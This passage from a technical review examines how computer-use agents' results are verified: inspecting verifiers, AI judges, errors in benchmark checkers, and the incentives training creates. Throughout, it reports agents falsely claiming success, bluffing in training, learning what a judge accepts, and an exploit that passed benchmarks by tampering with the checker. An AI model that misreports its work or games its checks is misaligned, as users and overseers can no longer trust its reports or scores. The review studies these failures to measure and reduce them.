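| Rejected, correctly | 29 | 136 | 85 |
| Rejected, wrongly | 0 | 4 | 3 |
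| Abstained on a success | 4 | 42 | 13 |
| Abstained on a failure | 9 | 37 | 37 |

In the earlier table, 66 successful attempts are counted as rejected. The verifier judged only seven of them to be failures and abstained on the other 59. When it marked an attempt as failed, it was almost always right.

Counting abstentions as failures lowers accuracy from 95.1% to 90.5% on AndroidWorld, from 88.7% to 79.5% on OSWorld, and from 91.6% to 86.4% on ScienceBoard. Accuracy falls most on OSWorld because more than half of the abstentions there were on successful attempts. Counting abstentions as successes instead would raise the number of accepted failures on AndroidWorld from 3 to 12 out of 41.

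Counting abstentions as failures suits a developer collecting training examples, but a customer who reads "not ordered" instead of "could not check" might order again.

Repeated checks can reduce abstentions. On a set of AndroidWorld attempts chosen largely because they were hard to judge, single runs of the verifier decided between 67% and 77% of cases. Sun and colleagues combined four runs, one of which could also inspect pictures. They kept any run's verdict unless another run contradicted it, in which case they abstained. The combination decided 87% of cases, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It wrongly rejected two attempts, compared with at least 20 for a majority vote that counted abstentions as rejections.

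### Looking at the screen and reading stored data

On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues also ran the verifier without access to stored data:

| | Screen only | Screen and stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts decided | 45% | 82% |
| Accuracy on decided attempts | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Successes recognized | 19 of 33 | 29 of 33 |
| Failures accepted | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

With access to stored data, the verifier recognized ten more successes without accepting more failures. Every additional correct decision relied on a file or an application's stored records. With the screen alone, the verifier was 77.0% accurate, slightly less than the simple screenshot judge, because it abstained on more than half of the attempts, but it accepted only half as many failures as that judge.

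This verifier can take a new screenshot, but it can't tap or click. The one in *Agentic Reward Modeling* can operate the interface as well as run shell commands and Python code, and operating the interface was more useful. On OSWorld attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, removing that ability lowered the verifier's agreement with the official checkers from 83.1% to 79.4%, while removing the shell and Python lowered it only to 82.0%. A verifier that can open the right menu or page may therefore not need the database for many tasks.

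In one of its cases, an agent had to switch on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer. It opened the menu and clicked the switch, but the menu closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. No judge could have told from the recording whether the setting was on. The verifier opened the menu again, saw that the switch was off and confirmed it with shell commands.

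The paper also uses a purchase as an example, in which an agent has to search for a book, order it and pay, while the verifier only has to open the order page. A verifier could check the battery order the same way at a shop whose database it can't read.

This verifier was 92.9% accurate when measured against labels that people had partly corrected. The best judge limited to the recording reached 84.7%, although it saw the last 15 screenshots and every action. ProRe, which relies mainly on probing the machine and less on the recording, reached 87.3%. All three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model doesn't explain the differences.

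### What inspection costs

On AndroidWorld, one verification by *VeriCUA* used about 39,000 tokens and took 97 seconds, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for an automatically written checker. Writing the checks takes about half of the verification time and evaluating their conditions takes another third, while looking around and reading the data together take less than ten seconds. The checks for a task can be reused for later attempts at it.

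Searching a recording uses many more tokens, because the model has to read many pictures. On the OSReward recordings from the previous section, *VeriCUA* used between 345,000 and 378,000 tokens per attempt, about ten times as many as three ordinary judges combined.

The extra work barely improved accuracy on ordinary recordings. The verifier scored 87.2% on the full set, and the same model judging each attempt in a single call scored 87.0%. On the hard cases, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, but rejecting every attempt would also score about 70% there. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures and so doesn't reward rejecting everything, rose from 65.2% to 68.3%.

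*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes searching a recording more efficient. Its judge first turns the attempt into a short written timeline, then picks one screenshot at a time and asks a specific question about it, for at most eight rounds. An experiment in which the decisive screenshot was always present motivated this design. Judgments got worse as more screenshots from the same attempt were added, but not when the added images were meaningless noise of the same size.

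On 278 deliberately difficult attempts, a version with 9 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a human expert. F1 combines precision P, the measure from the previous section, with recall R, the share of successful attempts that were accepted:

> F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In a test with larger models, the rounds of questions raised F1 only from 0.73 to 0.75, so most of the judge's performance came from the timeline. This judge never accesses the application, so like any other such judge, it would be unable to check the "Do Not Disturb" switch.

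### A judge with access can still be wrong

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, isolated the effect of access by giving the same models the same attempts with and without tools. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 attempts, covering web research, files and databases, and office programs. Access raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a mean gain of 0.13. The error rates show a less even picture:

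| Tasks | Model | False positive rate, without → with access | False negative rate, without → with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | GPT-5 mini | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% |
| Presentations | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5 mini | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% |
| Spreadsheets | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |
| Databases | GPT-5 mini | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% |
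| Databases | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |

On presentation tasks, access to the application helped the judges recognize successes but not failures. On database tasks, even with access, GPT-5 mini accepted more than a third of the failed attempts and DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted more than half.

The judges had usually looked in the right place. In about 90% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors on database tasks, it had either misinterpreted what a tool returned or drawn the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In a file task, an agent was asked to move all files with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each behind. The judge identified the strict reading, which the official checker used, but passed the attempt because the agent's reading was "defensible".

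A better model can make up for some missing access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without any tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them. Access doesn't always help, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 0.70 to 0.63 with access. All these models are about a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest models would do with the same tools.

### Checking the verifier's own claims

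*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that addresses such mistakes by splitting the work. One model searches the stored data and the record of the agent's actions, then proposes claims such as "the report gives a total of $1,147". A program checks exact values against the source. A separate model judges claims that need interpretation, and it sees only the claim and the passage cited for it. SAURON can mark a criterion as met only if checked claims support it.

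When SAURON can't settle a criterion, it counts the criterion as unmet rather than abstaining, and notes that the evidence is missing. A developer who keeps these notes with the score can therefore still tell "not done" from "could not check".

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on recorded attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at personal-assistant tasks. They inserted faults into copies of the recordings and compared SAURON's verdicts on the faulty and clean copies. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean copies. In one group of 49 faults, the record shows the agent's action but the stored data stay the same, as when a shop never saves an order. SAURON caught all 49 without a false alarm. Two other judges that received the full record of actions flagged the clean copies more often than the faulty ones.

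Comparing the two sources seems to matter more than checking the claims. In a separate test, SAURON had an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet criteria. The score fell by 0.15 without the record of actions and by only 0.03 without the claim checks. However, the faults were inserted artificially, and no agent was trying to deceive the verifier. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text an agent leaves in the stored data can still mislead the models that read it.

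Side effects need another kind of preparation, because looking for the battery order doesn't require a verifier to open the newsletter settings. In *SCOUT*'s tests, access to the machine helped verifiers judge whether an agent had completed its task, but not whether it had done harm along the way. The best judge without access scored 0.69 in F1 at detecting unsafe attempts, while two verifiers with access, designed to check completion, scored 0.29 and 0.39 on the same model. *SCOUT* reached 0.75 by first asking a model without tools to list what could have gone wrong in the task. The verifiers with access judged fresh attempts rather than the ones the judges saw, but this difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

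### Inspecting without changing anything

A verifier that can click "Save" can turn a failed attempt into a successful one. It can also destroy evidence by closing a dialog, or cause damage by deleting a file. *Agentic Reward Modeling* warns of accidental deletions and changed settings, and recommends running such verifiers on isolated machines with limited permissions.

The systems differ in how firmly they prevent this:

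- *VeriCUA* offers only a fixed list of read commands on a live machine and rejects arguments that could smuggle in others. It also compares a fingerprint of the stored data it plans to read before and after the check.
- SAURON reads through interfaces that can't write, and runs its own code on a copy of the files.
- *Agentic Reward Modeling*, when it runs several checks on the same machine, instructs the verifier to read only and has a second model look for violations. Either model can make a mistake.
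- *SCOUT* gives its verifier shell commands and control of the interface, so it could change what it inspects.

Even a read command can have side effects. Reading the clipboard on the Android emulator disturbs the screen, so *VeriCUA* does it last.

A snapshot limits the damage from such effects. On AndroidWorld, the harness saves the state of the emulated phone after the attempt and can restore it in about fifteen seconds, so every verification starts from the same state. But the harness takes the snapshot after the official checker has run, so the state the verifier inspects includes any changes the checker made.

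Shi and colleagues instead rebuild the final state by replaying the agent's recorded actions on a separate machine. This leaves the original untouched, but a pop-up window or a slow page can make the replay end in a different state, so they excluded office tasks whose final state they could not reproduce.

Nobody outside the company can take a snapshot of a real shop's state, so a verifier checking the battery order there would have to work in the customer's account, where the order history may show "Cancel" or "Buy again" next to the order. A harness that blocks every click, but lets the verifier open the order page and take a screenshot, is safer than an instruction not to press these buttons.

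## How often are the checkers wrong?

A benchmark's official checker determines an agent's score and often whether a verifier is counted as right. If the checker wrongly rejects a battery order, the agent loses a point, and a verifier that accepted the order appears to have given a false positive. On widely used benchmarks, roughly one in ten recorded failures seems to have been a success. Far fewer researchers have checked the recorded successes.

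### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 attempts that official checkers had marked as failures. They shuffled public recordings from five benchmarks and drew from each agent or application in turn, so that no single one dominated the sample.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed every recording separately. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the recordings, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' labels. The other 46 kept the label both models had given them.

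| Benchmark | What its checker reads | Failures reviewed | Successes wrongly rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files, settings and application state | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Database records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
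| **All** | | **150** | **16 (10.7%)** | **7 (4.7%)** | **5 (3.3%)** |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In one WebArena attempt, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker rejected the answer. Some tasks were broken, meaning that no agent could have completed them. One OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. On AssistantBench, one search engine returned an error and another required a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out.

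The absence of errors on WorkArena fits the earlier finding that database queries are strong evidence, but with only 24 attempts, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. The overall error rate of 15.3% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 22%, and it depends on who reviews the verdicts. On the 104 recordings that everyone reviewed, Claude Sonnet considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong.

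The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, not a false negative rate, which is a share of successful attempts. Suppose one in ten recorded failures is really a success and every recorded pass is correct. If a checker marks 60 of 100 attempts as failures, it has rejected 6 successes and accepted 40, so its false negative rate is 6 out of 46, or 13%. If it marks 90 of a weaker agent's 100 attempts as failures, it has rejected 9 successes and accepted 10, and the rate is 47%. This may partly explain why *AgentRewardBench* reports a much higher figure, with official checkers rejecting 44% of successes.

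An audit that reviews only the attempts marked as failures can't show how many attempts the checker wrongly accepted. A checker that accepted everything would pass, because there would be no failures to review. Corrections from such an audit can also only raise an agent's score, even if the score was already too high.

### WebArena's errors in both directions

For *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks, including the reference answers and checkers. They found goals that left out necessary details and checkers that broke easily. They moved many checks to network traffic, clarified the ambiguous instructions, repaired checks that didn't match their task, and made comparisons account for data type, so that "Jan" now matches "January".

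These repairs reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one agent tested. It is unclear from the wording whether this is a relative reduction or 11 percentage points, and the effect could differ for an agent that phrases its answers differently.

Some of the repairs make the benchmark stricter. In an example from the *WebArena Verified* documentation, an agent that should retrieve data misunderstands the task, opens the right page and retrieves nothing. The original checker passed this attempt because it tested only the page. The new checker also requires the agent to state that it retrieved data.

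Gan and colleagues measured how much such errors change a score. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four configurations, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to the websites. People then reviewed every recorded failure. They changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had succeeded, and they never relied on the agent's own notes alone.

| Step limit | Written guide | Passed by the checker | Passed after review |
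|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 49 | 58 |
| 15 | Yes | 49 | 61 |
| 25 | No | 43 | 57 |
| 25 | Yes | 51 | 63 |

The review changed 47 of the 468 recorded failures (10%) to successes. In the checker's original scores, agents without a guide did worse with more steps, completing 43 tasks instead of 49. After the review, the difference was one task. A developer who trusted the original scores might have cut the step limit, even though most of that gap came from the checker's errors.

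Errors in the other direction, where a checker passes a failed attempt, have received less attention. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that flaws in WebArena's text matching made it overestimate agents' performance by 5.2%. If a check only searches for the right answer within a message, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, or by writing that the right answer is not correct. Gan and colleagues could not have found such errors, because they reviewed only attempts marked as failures.

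Agent developers have also repaired WebArena for their own use. *Surfer 2* reports correcting 71 tasks with wrong labels and replacing some text comparisons with verdicts by AI judges. Such repairs may well be improvements, but they make scores hard to compare with those from the original benchmark.

### OSWorld before and after its repair

OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before releasing it in 2024. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), they still received about 300 reports of problems over the next 15 months, many from AI companies that used the benchmark. A team of about ten then spent two months fixing the problems, mostly by changing the checkers rather than the instructions, to keep new scores comparable with old ones.

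Some of the problems came from valid solutions that nobody had anticipated. One task asked the agent to combine two data files but didn't say what to do with their header rows. The repaired checker accepts every sensible way of combining them. Another task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Some agents also changed the empty line between them and others didn't, and the checker should accept both results. A task to change the background of the code editor VS Code was marked as impossible until agents managed it by installing an extension.

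In other tasks, the problem arose before the agent did anything. One set-up script placed the cursor on the ninth line of a document by pressing the "down" key eight times. If the word processor was still loading, the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place. The repaired script waits until the file is open.

XLANG Lab also made checkers ignore dollar signs in spreadsheet cells and tolerate small differences in color. Most of these repairs make the checkers accept more results, which reduces false negatives but can create false positives. In its announcement, XLANG Lab does not report how many wrong results the new checkers accept.

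The research group Epoch AI later reviewed all 361 tasks in the repaired benchmark and found serious errors in about 10% of them. Some checkers were too strict. For example, when a user asked for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, the checker accepted only searches with pick-up and return at noon. Another checker was too loose. When a user asked the agent to "zoom out a little bit" on a spreadsheet magnified to 260%, it accepted any lower value, even an unreadable 10%.

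The OSWorld attempts in the audit by Dong and colleagues also came from the repaired version, and 10 of the 57 verdicts on them were wrong. Repairs have continued since 2025, and Epoch AI found that the developers had changed about another 10% of the instructions after the big update. Part of any rise in OSWorld scores over the years may therefore come from better tasks and checkers rather than better agents.

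### When a verifier disagrees with the official checker

Reviewing every attempt takes a lot of work, so *VeriCUA* looks for suspicious labels where its verifier disagrees with the official verdict. The audit covers 814 recorded attempts from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. On 81 of them, the verifier reached a definite verdict that contradicted the official one. A second AI model, from a different family, judged each of the 81 without seeing either verdict. Its judgment matched the verifier's on 51 and the benchmark's on 20, and was inconclusive on the other 10.

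If all 51 official labels were wrong, they would make up 6% of the 814. But no person reviewed them. The adjudicating model was given the agent's actions and reasoning and at most ten screenshots, so it couldn't query the stored data or see every step. It could also have accepted an agent's confident but false account, a common weakness of AI judges. A third model, following the same procedure, gave a definite answer on 51 of the disputed attempts and agreed with the verifier on 34. The official labels in dispute are good candidates for human review, but they aren't proven errors.

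The audit also misses any error that the verifier shares with the checker. If both overlook a duplicate battery order, they agree and nobody looks at the attempt again.

Checker errors may also affect the verifier's results on live machines, where it appeared to accept 28 of 201 failed OSWorld attempts. *VeriCUA* attributes about 18 of these false positives to mistakes by the official checker but doesn't explain how it established this. If that is right, the verifier accepted only about 10 of 183 real failures, and its false positive rate falls from 14% to about 5%. The checker would also have been wrong about 9% of the failures it recorded, close to the shares that the two human-reviewed audits found.

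Comparing the corrected 5% with the other verifiers' uncorrected rates in that test would be unfair. The screenshot judge may have accepted some of the same 18 attempts, so correcting the labels could lower its false positive rate too. A fair comparison would score every verifier against the corrected labels.

Two programs that both read stored data can also disagree. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call tools, checked 19,850 attempts with two methods. One compared the database with the expected end state, and the other tested a list of conditions called assertions. The assertions rejected 561 attempts that the database comparison accepted, and accepted 998 that the comparison rejected. At least one of the two programs was therefore wrong in nearly 8% of attempts. Reviewers used the disagreements to find defective tasks and overly strict assertions, which a single checker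 would not have revealed.

### Six causes of wrong verdicts

| Cause | Example | Reported by | The same error in the battery task | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | "Fill all blank cells", without saying in which part of the sheet | XLANG Lab | The company has two offices | Rejects correct work |
| Condition too narrow | Only a noon pick-up time passes | Epoch AI | Only standard delivery passes, although the user didn't specify it | Rejects correct work |
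| Condition too loose | Any lower zoom level passes | Epoch AI | Any quantity above one passes | Accepts wrong work |
| Wrong expected value | The stored answer to a price calculation is 24.93 instead of 25.27 | Epoch AI | The checker contains the product code for AAA batteries | Rejects correct work, and may accept wrong work |
| Stale environment | A website removed the export function that the task needs | XLANG Lab | The shop no longer sells the batteries | Rejects every attempt |
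| State changed by an earlier run | One WebArena task can affect the outcome of another | *Surfer 2* | The previous agent's order is still in the database | Either |

Nobody has counted how often each cause occurs across benchmarks, but strict output formats seem to be a frequent one. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a manual audit of 20 randomly chosen test environments. One had a wrong expected value, and six had either a wrong value or an ambiguous output format. Some checkers required exact spacing between values or a particular field order that the instruction didn't mention.

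The causes need different repairs. A stale website calls for a new task or a stored copy of the site, while an unclear instruction needs clearer wording or a checker that accepts every reasonable reading. Loosening a narrow condition is riskier, because the new condition can easily be too loose. If a checker rejects "12 High St.", its author might change it to test only the number 12, and the checker would then pass an order sent to 12 Mill Lane.

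### Testing a checker before using it

A checker is a program, so its author can test it on attempts for which the right verdict is clear in advance. An agent that does nothing must fail, correct results must pass in all their variants, and near misses must fail. For the batteries, some useful tests would be:

| Test attempt | Right verdict | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Fail | An old order satisfies the checker |
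| A script places the order correctly | Pass | The expected value is wrong, or the site is broken |
| The agent reorders the batteries from the order history | Pass | The checker requires a particular route |
| The agent adds one pack at a time, and the shop stores two lines of one pack each | Pass | The checker requires a single line with a quantity of 2 |
| Everything is correct except the address | Fail | The checker ignores the address |

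The strictest of the three database checks shown earlier would wrongly reject the fourth attempt. The order is correct, but the check requires exactly one new row with a quantity of 2.

A checker can pass an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench's airline tasks to an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of them, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct outcome for those tasks is an unchanged database, which an agent also achieves by doing nothing. To tell a proper refusal from doing nothing, the checker must also test what the agent told the customer.

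Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they checked results, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves. Their recommendations include using an automatic solver to confirm that each task is possible, cleaning up completely between attempts, and examining surprising results. An easy task that every agent fails may be broken, and there may be a shortcut if agents pass only the hard tasks.

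Checkers that give partial credit need the same tests. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, ran all 240 of its checkers on the reference solution, an empty output folder and a set of corrupted files. Every reference solution received full marks, but 22 checkers gave the empty folder between 0.05 and 0.25 points out of 1, in some cases because the input files were unchanged.

Near misses scored much higher, between 0.75 and 0.79 in seven spreadsheet tasks where someone had replaced the formulas with fixed numbers. Such a sheet can look right but be wrong as soon as the data change. A developer who counts any score above 0.7 as a success would accept it.

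A program can produce many near misses, which take time to write by hand. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used official verdicts to score checkers written by AI models, so they first tested the official checkers. For customer-service tasks, they took an agent's run and removed the last action that changed the database. For command-line tasks, they cut a reference solution short or corrupted one of its output files. People reviewed every case in which the official verdict contradicted the intended one, and Zhang and colleagues did not use a verdict as a label if the checker had accepted a wrong result.

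They also tested whether their test attempts would catch a mistake in a checker, by deleting one of its conditions and running the tests again. In the battery example, deleting the address condition should make the order with the wrong address pass. If no verdict changes, none of the test attempts covers that condition, and a mistake in it would go unnoticed.

Testing a checker with an agent that does nothing also can't show whether the checker is open to tampering. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three programming benchmarks without solving any task. The official checkers ran their tests on a system the agent could modify and accepted the output.

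A checker should not score an attempt if the test was set up incorrectly. *EnvOS* (2026) tests its scoring with planted cases that include a wrong starting state and a logged request from before the attempt began. In both cases, the expected result is a set-up error rather than a pass or a failure. If the previous agent's battery order is still in the database at the start, a checker should also report the problem and leave the attempt unscored.

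When a checker accepts the reference solution, the task is possible, but the checker may still reject other correct solutions. This could have happened in nine environments audited in *ProbeAgent*, which accepted their reference solutions but which every agent had failed. Planned tests cover only the variants that someone thought of, and some of OSWorld's original checkers rejected valid solutions that its developers had not anticipated. A developer should therefore also have people review a random sample of real attempts, including some that the checker passed.

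## What does training on these checks teach an agent to report?

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts at a task, and a program gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then changes the model so that the behavior in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

Suppose an attempt at the battery order earns a reward of 1 if the orders table contains the right new order, and 0 otherwise. Like the benchmark scores described earlier, this reward doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

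Training can still change what the agent reports. In GRPO, a common method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is scored by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Wan and colleagues use groups of eight and apply the score to every step of an attempt, including the last. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and end with "order placed". Three of the failures end with the same words, and one ends with "I could not place the order". The average reward is 0.5, so each success scores +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The words "order placed" receive 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = +0.5, while the only honest report of a failure receives −0.5. A model that reads the page carefully could still learn to tell the two situations apart, but this reward doesn't require it to.

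### When does it pay to claim success?

A developer could put a price on the report by comparing it with a verifier's verdict. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. An agent has finished its work and only has to choose its closing message:

- A claim of success earns 1 if the verifier accepts it.
- A claim of success costs c if the verifier rejects it.
- An admission of failure earns 0.

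Let p be the agent's chance of having succeeded, a the verifier's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. The verifier accepts a claim with probability

> q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

The expected reward for claiming success is q − c(1 − q), which is positive when q is greater than c/(1 + c). For any verifier that does better than chance (a + b < 1), claiming therefore pays when

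> p > (c/(1 + c) − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a is larger than c/(1 + c), claiming pays even when the agent is certain that it failed.

With c = 0.3, c/(1 + c) is 0.231. The screenshot judge that *VeriCUA* used for comparison on OSWorld had a = 0.279 and b = 0.25. Because a is above 0.231, claiming success would earn the agent a positive reward on average, however unlikely it was to have succeeded. An agent that knew it had not ordered the batteries would still gain 0.279 − 0.3 × 0.721 = 0.06 on average by reporting that it had. The inspecting verifier had a = 0.139 and b = 0.287, so the agent would do better to admit failure whenever its chance of having succeeded was below (0.231 − 0.139)/0.574 = 0.16.

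The threshold depends heavily on the penalty:

| Cost of a rejected claim (c) | Perfect verifier | Screenshot judge | Inspecting verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any chance above 0% | Always pays | Always pays |
| 0.3 | 23% | Always pays | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 63% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| 3 | 75% | Never pays | Never pays |

The penalty can be too large. The inspecting verifier rejects 29% of real successes, so with a penalty above about 2.5, even an agent that was certain it had succeeded would do best to report failure. False negatives therefore limit how severely a developer can punish dishonest claims, which false positives make worthwhile for the agent.

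The calculation assumes that the agent can estimate p, that training brings it close to the best strategy, and that the error rates are the same for every attempt. The last assumption is the weakest. Both sets of rates come from an agent that had not trained against these verifiers, and training could teach an agent which kinds of failure a verifier tends to accept, which would raise a.

### Training with a verdict that nobody checks

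Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar incentive on small language models. In one experiment, a model reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. To call it buggy, the model must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward only if a test confirms the failure. Calling it correct earns a fixed reward without any check. Calling a buggy function correct is therefore a bluff that always earns the reward, like a false "order placed" report that no verifier checks.

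An agent should stay honest through training if an honest attempt earns more on average than a bluff, which here means reporting "correct" without checking. Before training, one of the models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. If a confirmed bug earns 1, bluffing and honest attempts break even when the bluff earns 0.735.

This comparison predicted the results well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions. When honesty brought more reward than bluffing at the start, no run ended with the model almost always bluffing. When honesty brought less, runs usually ended that way unless the model improved at honest attempts quickly enough. In a related logic task, the bluffing models still represented the right answer internally. A simple classifier of their activations, fitted before training, could still recover it.

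The same effect appeared here as in the eight battery attempts. Many functions in the training set were correct, and rewarding models for saying so also made them call buggy functions "correct" more often. Models therefore bluffed more at first, even when honesty earned slightly more reward, and recovered later.

Rewarding the honest verdict too highly also backfired. When an honest attempt earned three times the reward of a bluff, two models labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct. In another condition, answering "I don't know" to school mathematics problems earned the guaranteed reward, and the same comparison predicted whether the model kept trying. A developer who gives agents a fixed reward for admitting failure could run into this problem, because an agent can collect the reward without attempting the order.

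Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for honest attempts at first and lowering it once the model has improved. In three runs that did this on a harder logic task, the models gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. In runs that used the lower reward from the start, the rate was at most 47% after 160 training steps. None of these models operated any software, so the results support the reasoning behind the calculation above, but not its numbers for web agents.

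### Training on saved state

Most published training for computer-use agents rewards them for completing tasks. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on 10,858 tasks in desktop programs and imitation websites, with a reward between 0 and 1 computed from the application's state. One AI agent builds the starting state and a correct final state. Another writes the reward program from the instruction and the two states, without seeing how the first agent built them. When a single agent did both, the reward program tended to check whether the construction steps had been repeated rather than whether the task was done.

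In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate 5,856 agent attempts at tasks on automatically reconstructed copies of real websites. An evaluator had accepted each attempt after checking the final answer or the final state of the site, depending on the task.

| Trained model | Benchmark | Success before | Success after |
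|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym, 35 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| CUA-Gym, 397 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| WebAnything, 9 billion parameters | REAL (91 tasks) | 24.2% | 34.1% |
| | WebArena Verified | 16.4% | 29.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the CUA-Gym models were also trained to imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the reward may not account for the whole gain.

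In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used programs that check the final state, and a 9-billion-parameter model reached 68.7% on OSWorld. Before training, they removed tasks that the model almost always passed or almost always failed, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. This filtering is efficient, but it also removes many tasks for which the right report is "I could not do this". The model still fails many attempts at the remaining tasks, and those failures could teach it to report honestly if the reward covered its reports.

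Other researchers have used state-based rewards on purpose-built websites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) runs database queries on copies of websites and uses the results to select attempts for fine-tuning the agent. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), rewards based on backend state improved training, as did checking beforehand that each task was possible.

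None of these rewards scores whether the agent's report about its own work is true. Some, such as those in *REAL* by Garg and colleagues, score the agent's answer to a question, but that answer is the result the user asked for rather than a report on the agent's work.

*WebAnything* trains its model only on accepted attempts, which include few or no examples of an agent admitting that it failed a task. Training can also improve task completion while lowering scores for reporting results. On WebArena Verified, success on tasks that change something rose from 10.5% to 42.0%, but success on tasks that retrieve information fell from 20.8% to 12.0%. Ignoring errors in answer format raises the trained model's retrieval score to 32.3%. Xie, Cai and colleagues did not rescore the original model this way, so formatting may not explain the whole decline.

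Training an agent on task completion can still make its reports more reliable, because it fails less often. Suppose an agent reports 90% of its failures as successes, the share that Kumar and colleagues measured, both before and after training. If its success rate rises from 62.2% to 72.6%, as it did for the larger CUA-Gym model, the proportion of its success claims that are false drops from 35% to 25%. Even if training made it claim success after every failure, that proportion would be 27%, so the user would still benefit although the agent had become less honest about its failures.

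### Training on a judge's verdict

An agent trained with a judge can also raise its reward by learning what the judge accepts. Wan and colleagues measured this on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, a presentation program and the operating system. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with four rewards and also graded every training attempt with OSWorld's official checkers. SeekJudge is their own judge, and CUAJudge checks screenshots against a list of key points.

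| Reward during training | Rise in attempts passed by the reward | Rise in attempts passed by official checkers | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official checkers | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 25.6% |

After 75 training steps with CUAJudge, the agent was much better at passing the judge but only slightly better at passing the checkers. CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points below the checkers' at the start and 17.7 points above it by the end. Checkers rejecting correct work are unlikely to explain this 25-point change, since they were just as strict at the start.

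SeekJudge shows that a judge can also provide a good reward for training. Averaged over two models, agents trained with this judge scored 3.3 points higher on new tasks than those trained with the official checkers. Each area had at most 23 test tasks, but the gain was nearly three times its standard error.

SeekJudge's reward also slightly penalizes false reports. The judge sorts each step into one of nine classes, including "false_claim", which scores −0.15. The reward includes twice the average step score, so a false claim at the end of a 15-step attempt lowers the reward by 2 × 0.15/15 = 0.02. This can matter when the other scores in a group are almost equal, but it is far smaller than the penalties in the calculation above.

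The class also covers only some false reports. It applies when the agent skips something and then claims to have finished, but not when an earlier wrong action caused the failure. An agent that enters the wrong delivery address and reports "order placed" gets a penalty for the address but none for the report. Adding all the step scores raised one model's success on new presentation tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Wan and colleagues did not test the effect of this class alone or measure whether false claims became rarer.

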